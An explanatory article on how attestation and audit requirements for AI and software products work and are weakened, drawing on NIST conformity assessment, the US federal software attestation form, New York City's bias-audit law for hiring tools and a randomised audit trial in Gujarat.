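# Attestation and audit requirements in AI safety conformance schemes, and how they are weakened

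## What conformance claims, attestations and audits are

A conformance claim is a statement that a product, model or organisation meets a specified standard, law or framework. AI companies make such claims routinely. For example, a developer may announce that it followed its own safety framework before releasing a model, or a vendor may tell a hospital that its software complies with a state law. Making a claim takes almost no effort, so a reader can rely on it only as far as somebody has gathered evidence for it, checked that evidence and accepted responsibility for the result.

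Standards bodies use the term conformity assessment for the procedure that shows whether a product, process, system, person or organisation fulfils specified requirements. In an attestation, a named person or body signs a statement that those requirements are met and takes responsibility for it. An audit is a systematic check of a claim against stated criteria, using evidence and ending in a reported conclusion. Either can exist without the other. For example, an executive can sign an attestation for a system that nobody has checked.

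### From a standard to a claim that others can trust

NIST, the US government's standards institute, presents the process of checking conformance in a set of slides as four questions: how should the product perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and "What about assurances next week?" In more detail, the process has six steps. Somebody writes a requirement. The company, or a laboratory working for it, produces evidence such as test results, inspection reports or logs. A reviewer compares the evidence with the requirement and reaches a decision. A person or body signs a statement of the result. The statement, or part of it, goes to the regulator, the buyers or the public. Because products change, somebody then repeats enough of the work at intervals to keep the statement valid, a step specialists call surveillance.

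A fault at one step carries through to the rest. The NIST primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) gives the example of a coffee pot. If the buyer wants assurance of electrical safety but the standard covers only the cord, even a flawless test leaves the heating element unexamined. Similarly, a careful test of how a chatbot handles dangerous requests in English would not support a claim about its behaviour in Hindi.

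Renewal is the hardest step to apply to AI. The FCC, the US communications regulator, requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to retest samples of certified products and report every year. That works for a transmitter whose design doesn't change. But AI companies constantly change the model, the software around it and the settings, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

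### Who does the assessing

Conformity assessors are classified by their relation to the sale. The first party is the supplier, the second is the customer, and a third party is independent of both. A supplier that assesses its own product and puts the result in writing issues a supplier's declaration of conformity, commonly called a self-attestation. Carnahan and Phelps say that schemes generally use these declarations where a failure would do little harm, where penalties for selling a faulty product are adequate, or where somebody can remove such products from the market. A customer's own assessment is second-party, as when a bank sends its engineers to test a vendor's model before buying it. Few customers have the staff or bargaining power to do this.

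Certification is a third party's attestation that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The certifier's independence is limited because, according to NIST's slides, it has a financial interest in the assessment, which somebody pays for, though it has none in the sale. Many well-known certificates cover a management system, meaning the way an organisation runs some part of its business, so a company can hold one without anybody having tested what it sells. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this distinction for ISO 27001, the information-security standard, which governs how a company manages security rather than how a deployed AI model behaves. A model can also respond differently to inputs that nobody tried when the certifier visited.

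Accreditation is one level above certification. An accreditation body examines certifiers, laboratories and inspectors, and formally recognises them as competent and impartial. An AI company can therefore be certified by a certifier that is itself accredited. Accreditation bodies have no equivalent body above them. They declare their own conformity to ISO/IEC 17011, a standard written for them, and often submit to peer review. Even a long chain of third parties ends in a self-declaration, which is a reason to care about penalties and records as well as independence.

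### A worked example: the federal software attestation

Between 2022 and 2026 the US government imposed an attestation requirement on its software suppliers, tried to strengthen it, and then withdrew it. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), memorandum M-22-18 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, required federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using most outside software. Self-attestation was the minimum, and an agency could demand a third-party assessment if the product was critical enough.

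The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the common form. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required the chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, to sign it. Earlier drafts had not allowed a designee to sign, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. The signatory attested to four groups of practices: building software in secure environments, with separation, logging and multi-factor authentication; making a good-faith effort to keep the source code supply chain trustworthy; keeping records of where code came from; and running automated checks for vulnerabilities, with a process for handling any that are found.

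The signatory attested only "to the best of my knowledge", and the company had to keep records of code origin only "to the greatest extent feasible". A company could attest for everything it made or for listed products, and the attestation covered later versions until the company told the agencies that its practices had changed. Makers of outside components built into the product did not have to attest to them. OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023) also exempted proprietary software that is free to the public, such as web browsers, on the ground that users have no chance to negotiate with the producer. OMB issued the update two days before the first original collection deadline and postponed the deadlines. They eventually fell on 11 June 2024 for critical software and 11 September 2024 for the rest, according to DevOps Digest's *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure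 Software Attestation Form*.

A company that could not sign could name the practices it lacked, describe what it did instead and submit a plan to close the gap. The agency could then keep using the software if it also asked OMB for an extension. A company could also attach an assessment by an approved third-party assessor, in which case nobody at the company had to sign.

A wilfully false statement could be a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the general federal statute on lying to the government. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also warned contractors about the False Claims Act, a civil law the Justice Department uses against those who obtain federal money by deceit. These are serious threats, but they depend on someone discovering the falsehood, and the scheme did not assign anyone to look for it. Agencies could ask for supporting records "as needed". CISA estimated that the form would take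 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including gathering the data, which leaves little time for new testing.

President Biden tried to add the missing check in an order of 16 January 2025, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). He complained in it that some suppliers commit to security practices but leave well-known exploitable flaws unfixed. Under the order, suppliers would send CISA their attestations with supporting records. CISA would check every form for completeness and continuously test a sample against the records. The National Cyber Director would publish the results by company and software version and could refer failures to the Attorney General. The order allowed up to 180 days for the checking programme to begin, but President Trump removed these provisions after 141 days in *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*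 (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* called the effect unclear because the procurement rules meant to make the earlier scheme binding on contractors were still pending.

The attestation requirement ended on 23 January 2026, when OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), memorandum M-26-05, rescinded both earlier memoranda. It called the process "unproven and burdensome" and criticised it for putting compliance ahead of real investment in security and for ignoring insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but each must now write an assurance policy that fits its own risks. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) reads this as a move away from a single rule for every agency. Both administrations had noticed much the same weakness, that a signed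 form did not guarantee good security, but Biden's responded by checking the attestations while Trump's stopped requiring them. Neither gave figures in these documents for how many attestations were false or how much security had improved, so "unproven" is a fair description of both the requirement and its withdrawal.

For AI developers, the relevant supplement to the practices behind the form is NIST's SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It adds tasks such as protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft and tampering, and checking the integrity of training data. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues describe the supplement as a starting point, "not a checklist", and expect organisations to adapt or omit items. It covers only cybersecurity, and only during model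 development, not deployment or operation. They also acknowledge that it is hard to track completely how a model's weights were produced, and ask organisations to document the parts that secure practices do not cover. Buyers and producers can agree on who performs each task and how each will attest to it. Without such an agreement, a company could omit much of the supplement and still defend the claim "we follow SP 800-218A".

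### Seven questions to ask of any clause

Calder, an invented company, sells an assistant that sorts patients' messages to a clinic by urgency. Its website says, "Calder Triage conforms to the Safe Triage Standard." Suppose that a law governs this claim. How much the law adds to the claim depends on the answers to seven questions. If any one answer is weak, Calder can still make the claim, but a clinic learns almost nothing from it.

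1. Whom does the clause bind, and who decides that? The law binds makers of systems that "determine" urgency and lets each maker classify its own product. Calder concludes that its assistant only suggests a ranking. The claim is now a slogan, and no regulator knows that there was anything to enforce.
2. Who attests? The law accepts a statement from "the company", so a web page will do. When the assistant puts a message about chest pain at the bottom of the queue, every manager can say that the wording came from another department.
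3. What does the attestation cover? Calder tested version 2.1 in March, on messages in English. By September the clinic is running version 3.0 on messages in English and Spanish. The claim mentions neither version nor language, and as a report on March it remains accurate.
4. Which records must the company keep? The law asks for "appropriate documentation". Calder keeps the final score of 96 per cent and deletes the test messages after thirty days. An investigator cannot rerun the test, or find out whether the other 4 per cent were coughs or strokes.
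5. What may the auditor see? Calder gives its outside auditor the written policies and an afternoon with two managers. She sees neither the model nor the log of complaints. She reports, correctly, that the policies match the standard.
6. What do the regulator and the public receive? The auditor gets full access, finds eleven faults and certifies the product on condition that Calder repairs them. Clinics see the certificate. The conditions are in the full report, which the regulator receives only on request and has no reason to request.
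7. What follows from failure? The regulator does learn of the faults. The law gives Calder ninety days to repair them, renewable, with no fine and no duty to tell the clinics. The claim stays up, and asking for more time costs Calder less than the repairs.

None of these versions requires anyone at Calder to lie. Critics call the versions that involve an auditor "audit washing", meaning the use of a weak audit to lend credibility to a system that does not deserve it. The same charge recurs in the history of New York City's law on hiring software. CISA's form dealt well with who signs and with the possible penalties for lying, but it was weak on records and weaker on outside access, which was enough to leave agencies uncertain.

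### The case for compulsory checks, and the case against

Calder's customers cannot fix this by reading more carefully, because the evidence is inside the company. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone will not solve the problem either, because some of the detail is legitimately confidential, much of it needs an expert to interpret, and outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Developers that let outsiders in do so under private contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that carry out such assessments, among them METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the answer, but the point about hidden evidence does not depend on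 their word.

The market does not reliably reward the honest firm. Suppose a rival of Calder's spends $300,000 a year on testing and makes the same claim on its website. A clinic sees two identical claims and buys the cheaper product. The rival can cut its testing or lose the sale, and if enough firms cut testing, the claim becomes uninformative. Regulators and large buyers still use it in tenders, in contracts, and in court when a company argues that it met the standard. This is the usual argument for requiring outside checks. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says AI companies should have to prove that their systems perform as claimed throughout the life of the system. Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits with deep access to non-public information, graded by how much confidence each gives. They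 also want governments to write audit requirements into procurement. OMB used procurement to set requirements for software but has since stopped.

One serious objection to requiring these checks is that they cost money, and the cost falls hardest on small firms, which have fewer sales over which to spread it. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system. It also reported that Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, worried mandatory licensing would build a "regulatory moat" around the companies already in the market. OpenAI told NTIA it favoured licensing for the most capable future models, which may lend some support to that worry. Wasi and colleagues likewise note that standards can become trade barriers when incumbents capture them or when small firms cannot afford to comply. World Trade Organization rules already bar countries from applying conformity procedures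 more strictly than they need to for adequate confidence that products conform, given the risks.

Much of the worry that audit requirements cost too much and protect large companies from competition is about which companies must be audited. A law can require audits only for the largest developers, or only for high-risk uses, and let start-ups declare their own conformance. That helps, but it makes it more important who decides which companies need an audit.

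The objection that compulsory checks come too early is harder to answer. If nobody yet knows how to test for a given danger, a compulsory audit may certify the wrong thing and write a poor test into law. Brundage and colleagues accept that their two highest grades of audit are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. But the objection applies only to the part of a clause that asks an auditor to judge whether a model is safe, which requires a sound method. A company can name a signatory, state which version it tested, keep the test data and tell its customers about a failure without any new science.

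## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 after two postponements. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have collected the audits that employers published, and state auditors have examined the agency that enforces the law, so there is unusually good evidence of how the law works in practice.

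### Duties and fines

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion when screening people for a job or promotion. Spreadsheets and spam filters fall outside it. Ranking CVs for a recruiter counts as screening even if the recruiter makes the final choice, but searching a CV bank for people to invite to apply does not. The law's duties protect only people who have applied for a specific post or are up for promotion, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

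The law places its duties on the employer, not the vendor that built the tool, although a vendor may commission an audit and offer it to customers. An auditor is disqualified if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. Auditors don't need the city's approval, and the company that wants the audit still chooses and pays them, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

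Before using the tool, the employer must post on its careers page the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the date it began using the tool. It doesn't have to publish the full audit, and nobody at the company has to sign anything. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, though a general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must say which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and how to ask for an alternative selection process, but DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) adds that the employer doesn't have to provide one.

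The law sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation. The penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York sets the amounts at $375, then $1,350, then $1,500. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, and note that the law leaves unclear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

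### The impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of one calculation. A group's selection rate is the number of its members whom the tool selects, divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. These figures come from a worked example in the city's rule:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
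| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

Black applicants advanced at 84 per cent of the rate for white applicants. The auditor also compares the rates for men and women, and for combinations of sex and race such as Asian women.

Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, object that this is unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those are men, 8 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women advance. The impact ratio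 for interviews is then 0.25, and the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

Local Law 144 does not set a pass mark for audits. US federal guidelines generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the four-fifths rule), but the city's law has no such threshold. In one worked example in the city's rule, a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, too few for the ratio itself to mean much, but an employer could publish such a result and keep using the tool. DCWP confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions" whatever the audit finds. Other laws against discrimination still apply, though the city's Commission on Human Rights, rather than DCWP, enforces the city's own. Compliance with Local Law 144 is therefore evidence that someone measured the tool, but not that the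 tool is fair.

### How an employer can publish nothing

The rule defines "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. An employer has to commission an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, a bank and a hospital might license the same CV-scoring software, with neither letting the score overrule anything else. If the bank gives the score 40 per cent of the marks, and experience and education 30 per cent each, it needs a yearly audit. If the hospital gives experience 40 per cent, and the score and education 30 per cent each, it doesn't. Applicants cannot see the weights, and the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone how it concluded that it needs no audit.

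In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying by having 155 students from a Cornell lecture class search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. They drew 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, and gave each student up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about any audits or notices the search had missed.

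Eighteen of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates, and only 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The researchers stress that the 95 per cent without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also be hiding an audit, or have posted one where the students didn't look. The researchers call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds nothing cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, and so cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance.

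Of the 26 employers that answered the students' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. These self-selected replies are weak evidence of which explanations are common among the other 365 employers. The students submitted no applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers lawfully sent by email. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs.

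There is better evidence that some employers commission an audit and then don't publish it. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and declined to post it. Some said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but took it down before the students began to search and did not respond when the researchers asked about it. The researchers say this is consistent with selective publication but doesn't prove it, since the employer may have stopped using the tool.

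Employers have an incentive to hide a bad audit result. Failing to post an audit risks a modest city fine if the violation is noticed, but posting a low ratio gives a plaintiff or regulator evidence of disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. A discrimination case can cost far more than the fine. Employers in the city still have good reason to worry about such cases. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give them low priority, but New York State wrote disparate impact expressly into its own human rights law that December, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

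### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports by 11 auditors. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which argues for stricter audits, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

Fifty-three per cent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the nine low ratios out of 386, because an audit may report dozens of ratios and needs only one low figure to count here. It does complicate the claim that employers withheld bad results, since many employers and vendors published numbers that a plaintiff might use. Fear of lawsuits therefore cannot be the only reason others published nothing.

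The reported numbers are often hard to interpret. The rule normally requires historical data from real use of the tool, but allows test data if there isn't enough historical data. DCWP leaves the auditor to judge what counts as enough, and sets no requirements for the test data. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In some of these audits, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in others the data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither kind of audit shows how the tool treats real applicants.

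Several employers may pool their historical data in one audit, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Each may rely on the result if it contributed data or has never used the tool before. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some of the same results. The rule may well permit this, but it was often impossible to tell how much of an audit reflected the hiring practices of the employer that posted it.

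Auditors must report how many applicants didn't state their race or sex, but they leave these applicants out of the calculation, and DCWP forbids auditors to infer the missing information. About 83 per cent of the audits were missing such data. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could affect the results by assuming that every unidentified applicant belonged to one group and that the tool had either rejected or selected them all. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* identified applicants, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

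In the city's own example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 applicants were unidentified. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 170/640 (27 per cent) or as high as 420/640 (66 per cent), depending on how many of the 250 were selected. Against the white rate of 51.7 per cent, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27, while the audit reports 0.84. In the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test in this way might have been below 0.8. They accept that their assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28 per cent, which is still a lot of uncertainty to leave out of a published summary.

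An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because a few people can change it substantially. This is statistically sound, but it leaves the smallest groups with the least protection. Wright and colleagues found that it removed 20 per cent of the ratios in the audit reports they examined, mostly for Indigenous groups.

Some audits also broke the rules or got the arithmetic wrong. Fifty-four per cent contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the rule requires. In 86 per cent, the researchers could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool, which the law requires the employer to publish. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had overwritten the earlier audit by posting the new one at the same address. Even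 so, Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems to non-compliance, and most of what they criticise is lawful.

Companies still advertised the results. One audit that used only test data came with a colour-coded dashboard showing every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. This is the strongest support for the charge of audit washing, since the law requires an audit that companies can cite but sets no standard for what they may claim about it.

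### What the city did about it

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in report 2024-N-6, published in December 2025. The department had relied almost entirely on complaints, which was unlikely to work well because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone how much weight it had. The few who did suspect it had trouble reporting it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the state auditors' test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The number of complaints was "extremely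 low", in their words, and the department had not tried to find out why.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The department's reviewers had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The choice of companies matters more than the difference in findings. The 32 came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled of employers that had published audits, so the department checked only companies that had at least tried to comply and could not have caught one that posted nothing.

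In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research the shortage of complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state auditors had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains if employers expect tougher enforcement, but their account of the reply suggests that the department refused the measures most likely to reveal violations. Without those measures, the department is unlikely to find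 evidence of widespread non-compliance even if it exists.

The department may have the power to investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no such power, but the Comptroller's auditors later concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

The department's leadership and resources changed in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November client alert, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The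 department's treatment of hiring tools shows less sign of change. The proposed rules that WilmerHale lists concern hidden fees and AI chatbots. The department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, links to no rule later than the 2023 one and mentions no list of audits or enforcement action.

### Closing the gap

Wright and colleagues would first end employers' power to exempt themselves, by applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. At present, employers can avoid the audit by relying less on their software, and that reduced reliance may well be good for candidates. A broader definition would remove this incentive and require audits even at firms whose recruiters barely look at the score. Wright and colleagues would also like a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary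 one, and some legal protection for employers that publish honestly, so that hiding a bad result is no longer the safer choice.

Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and the agency to keep every audit in one public place. This would save researchers hundreds of hours and stop employers from overwriting old results, but it would not reach employers that believe, or pretend to believe, that they are exempt. The city could require employers that use scoring software but consider it outside the law to file a short signed statement giving their reasons. This would cost far less than an audit, and the agency could check a sample of the statements against how much weight recruiters actually give the scores.

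## A field experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies under audit usually choose and pay their auditor, which gives auditors in New York and elsewhere a reason to be lenient. Outsiders can seldom tell how often auditors are lenient, because they rarely have an independent measurement to compare with the auditor's report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) obtained such measurements for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat during a two-year randomised trial of a different way to choose and pay auditors, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

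### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories with high pollution potential, which submit the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired a certified audit firm, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported the readings. The safeguards were strict on paper. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and disconnection of its water and electricity.

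Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for a report, and some people said that one could cost as little as 10,000. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

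### The new rules

The researchers listed 633 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to need an audit. Just before the 2009 audit season, they randomly assigned half to a new audit system. They then removed plants that turned out to be exempt, applying the same criteria to both groups, which left 233 plants under the new system and 240 under the old.

Plants had to accept an auditor assigned at random, so they could no longer shop for a lenient one. Each auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever it reported, from a central pool raised for the study. The fee covered the average cost of an honest audit and left a small profit.

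The researchers also had staff from independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutant at the same place in the same way, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not the dates. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, as judged by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

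Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules, to find out how honest their auditors were. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey took 2,953 samples at 408 plants from both groups, whether or not they had submitted an audit.

### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

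The legal limit for suspended particulates in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over this limit, but 59 per cent exceeded it when re-measured. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 per cent of the re-measurements fell in that range. If plants had been aiming to pass narrowly, the re-measurements would have clustered there too. The researchers concluded that auditors were making up numbers low enough to pass.

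Across all air and water pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules were false passes. The new rules cut that by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the whole change, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-measurements.

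Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, from 57 per cent, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Capping a few extreme readings among the plants under the old rules lowers the average effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had reason to think those readings genuine.

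The regulator's penalties explain why the worst polluters reacted most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Accurate audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. New York's hiring law has no pass mark, so an employer there would have less reason to respond to an accurate audit, apart from the fear of a lawsuit.

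### The auditor's arithmetic

The researchers estimated that travelling to a plant, taking samples and having them analysed cost about 26,000 rupees, which an auditor saves by inventing the readings. The auditor's other costs are the same either way, so they don't affect the incentive to invent readings.

Under the old rules, an auditor that invented its readings kept its whole fee of 24,000 rupees, while one that measured honestly lost 2,000 rupees and might also lose the client if the results were bad.

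With random assignment and a fixed fee of 45,000, an auditor no longer loses a client by reporting honestly. The fee covers the cost of honest work, but an honest auditor keeps only 19,000 of it, while one that invents its readings keeps all 45,000.

Re-measurement can make honest auditing more profitable than cheating. Suppose an auditor has ten plants, each with a one-in-five chance of being checked. Inventing all the readings saves 260,000 rupees, but the chance of at least one check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Cheating therefore pays unless detection costs the auditor about 290,000 rupees, which is a year and a half of honest profit. An auditor will measure if it expects to lose its certificate, but may not if it expects only a warning letter. Paying for accuracy also reduces the gain from cheating. An auditor that measures nothing and falls in the lowest accuracy band keeps 35,000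 rupees per plant, compared with 26,500 for one that measures everything and reaches the highest band, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating.

*Audit the Auditors* (2026) derives a similar relationship in a formal model. The auditor's best level of effort is *paL*/*k*, where *p* is the chance that the client has a problem to find, *a* is the rate at which somebody verifies the auditor's work, *L* is the auditor's loss if the check exposes a failure, and *k* reflects the cost of effort. If nobody verifies the work, *a* is zero and so is effort, however severe the penalty. In the model, a checker who decides case by case checks less when auditors have more to lose, while one who commits to a rate in advance checks more. This supports announcing the rate, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

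### What follows from one trial

The researchers tested the rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so there are only hints about which rules mattered. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, though not at plants under the new ones. Neither comparison was randomised. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), an early argument for independent AI audits, cites the trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common pool pays them, but random assignment of auditors or re-measurement may have contributed as much to the result.

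Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Its regulator began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees in January 2015. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator had still not introduced on-site re-measurement four years later. Officials reviewed the audit reports instead. 3ie suggests that limited staff and money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. The trial is therefore weak evidence for the scheme that Gujarat now has, since auditors' incentive to report accurately depends heavily on the missing check. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the reform but did not adopt it.

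The strongest later evidence suggests that choosing auditors at random can help without the rest of the package. Italian mayors used to choose the professionals who audited their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term expired, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched. After the switch, net budget surpluses rose by 8 per cent and debt repayments by 9 per cent, mainly because towns collected more property tax. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57 per cent to 1 per cent.

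These figures measure the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of audits, and Italian auditors advise towns as well as audit them. The improvement was greatest where mayors had probably had the most influence over their auditors. It also increased with the auditors' expertise, which Vannutelli takes as a sign of a possible trade-off between independence and knowledge. In December 2019 large cities regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

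The Gujarat results are harder to apply to AI because much of an AI audit is judgement. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the two readings. It could also rerun a test of whether a model gives dangerous chemical advice, if the developer has kept that version of the model and the test settings. But nobody can re-measure the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low, and two competent auditors may disagree about it in good faith.

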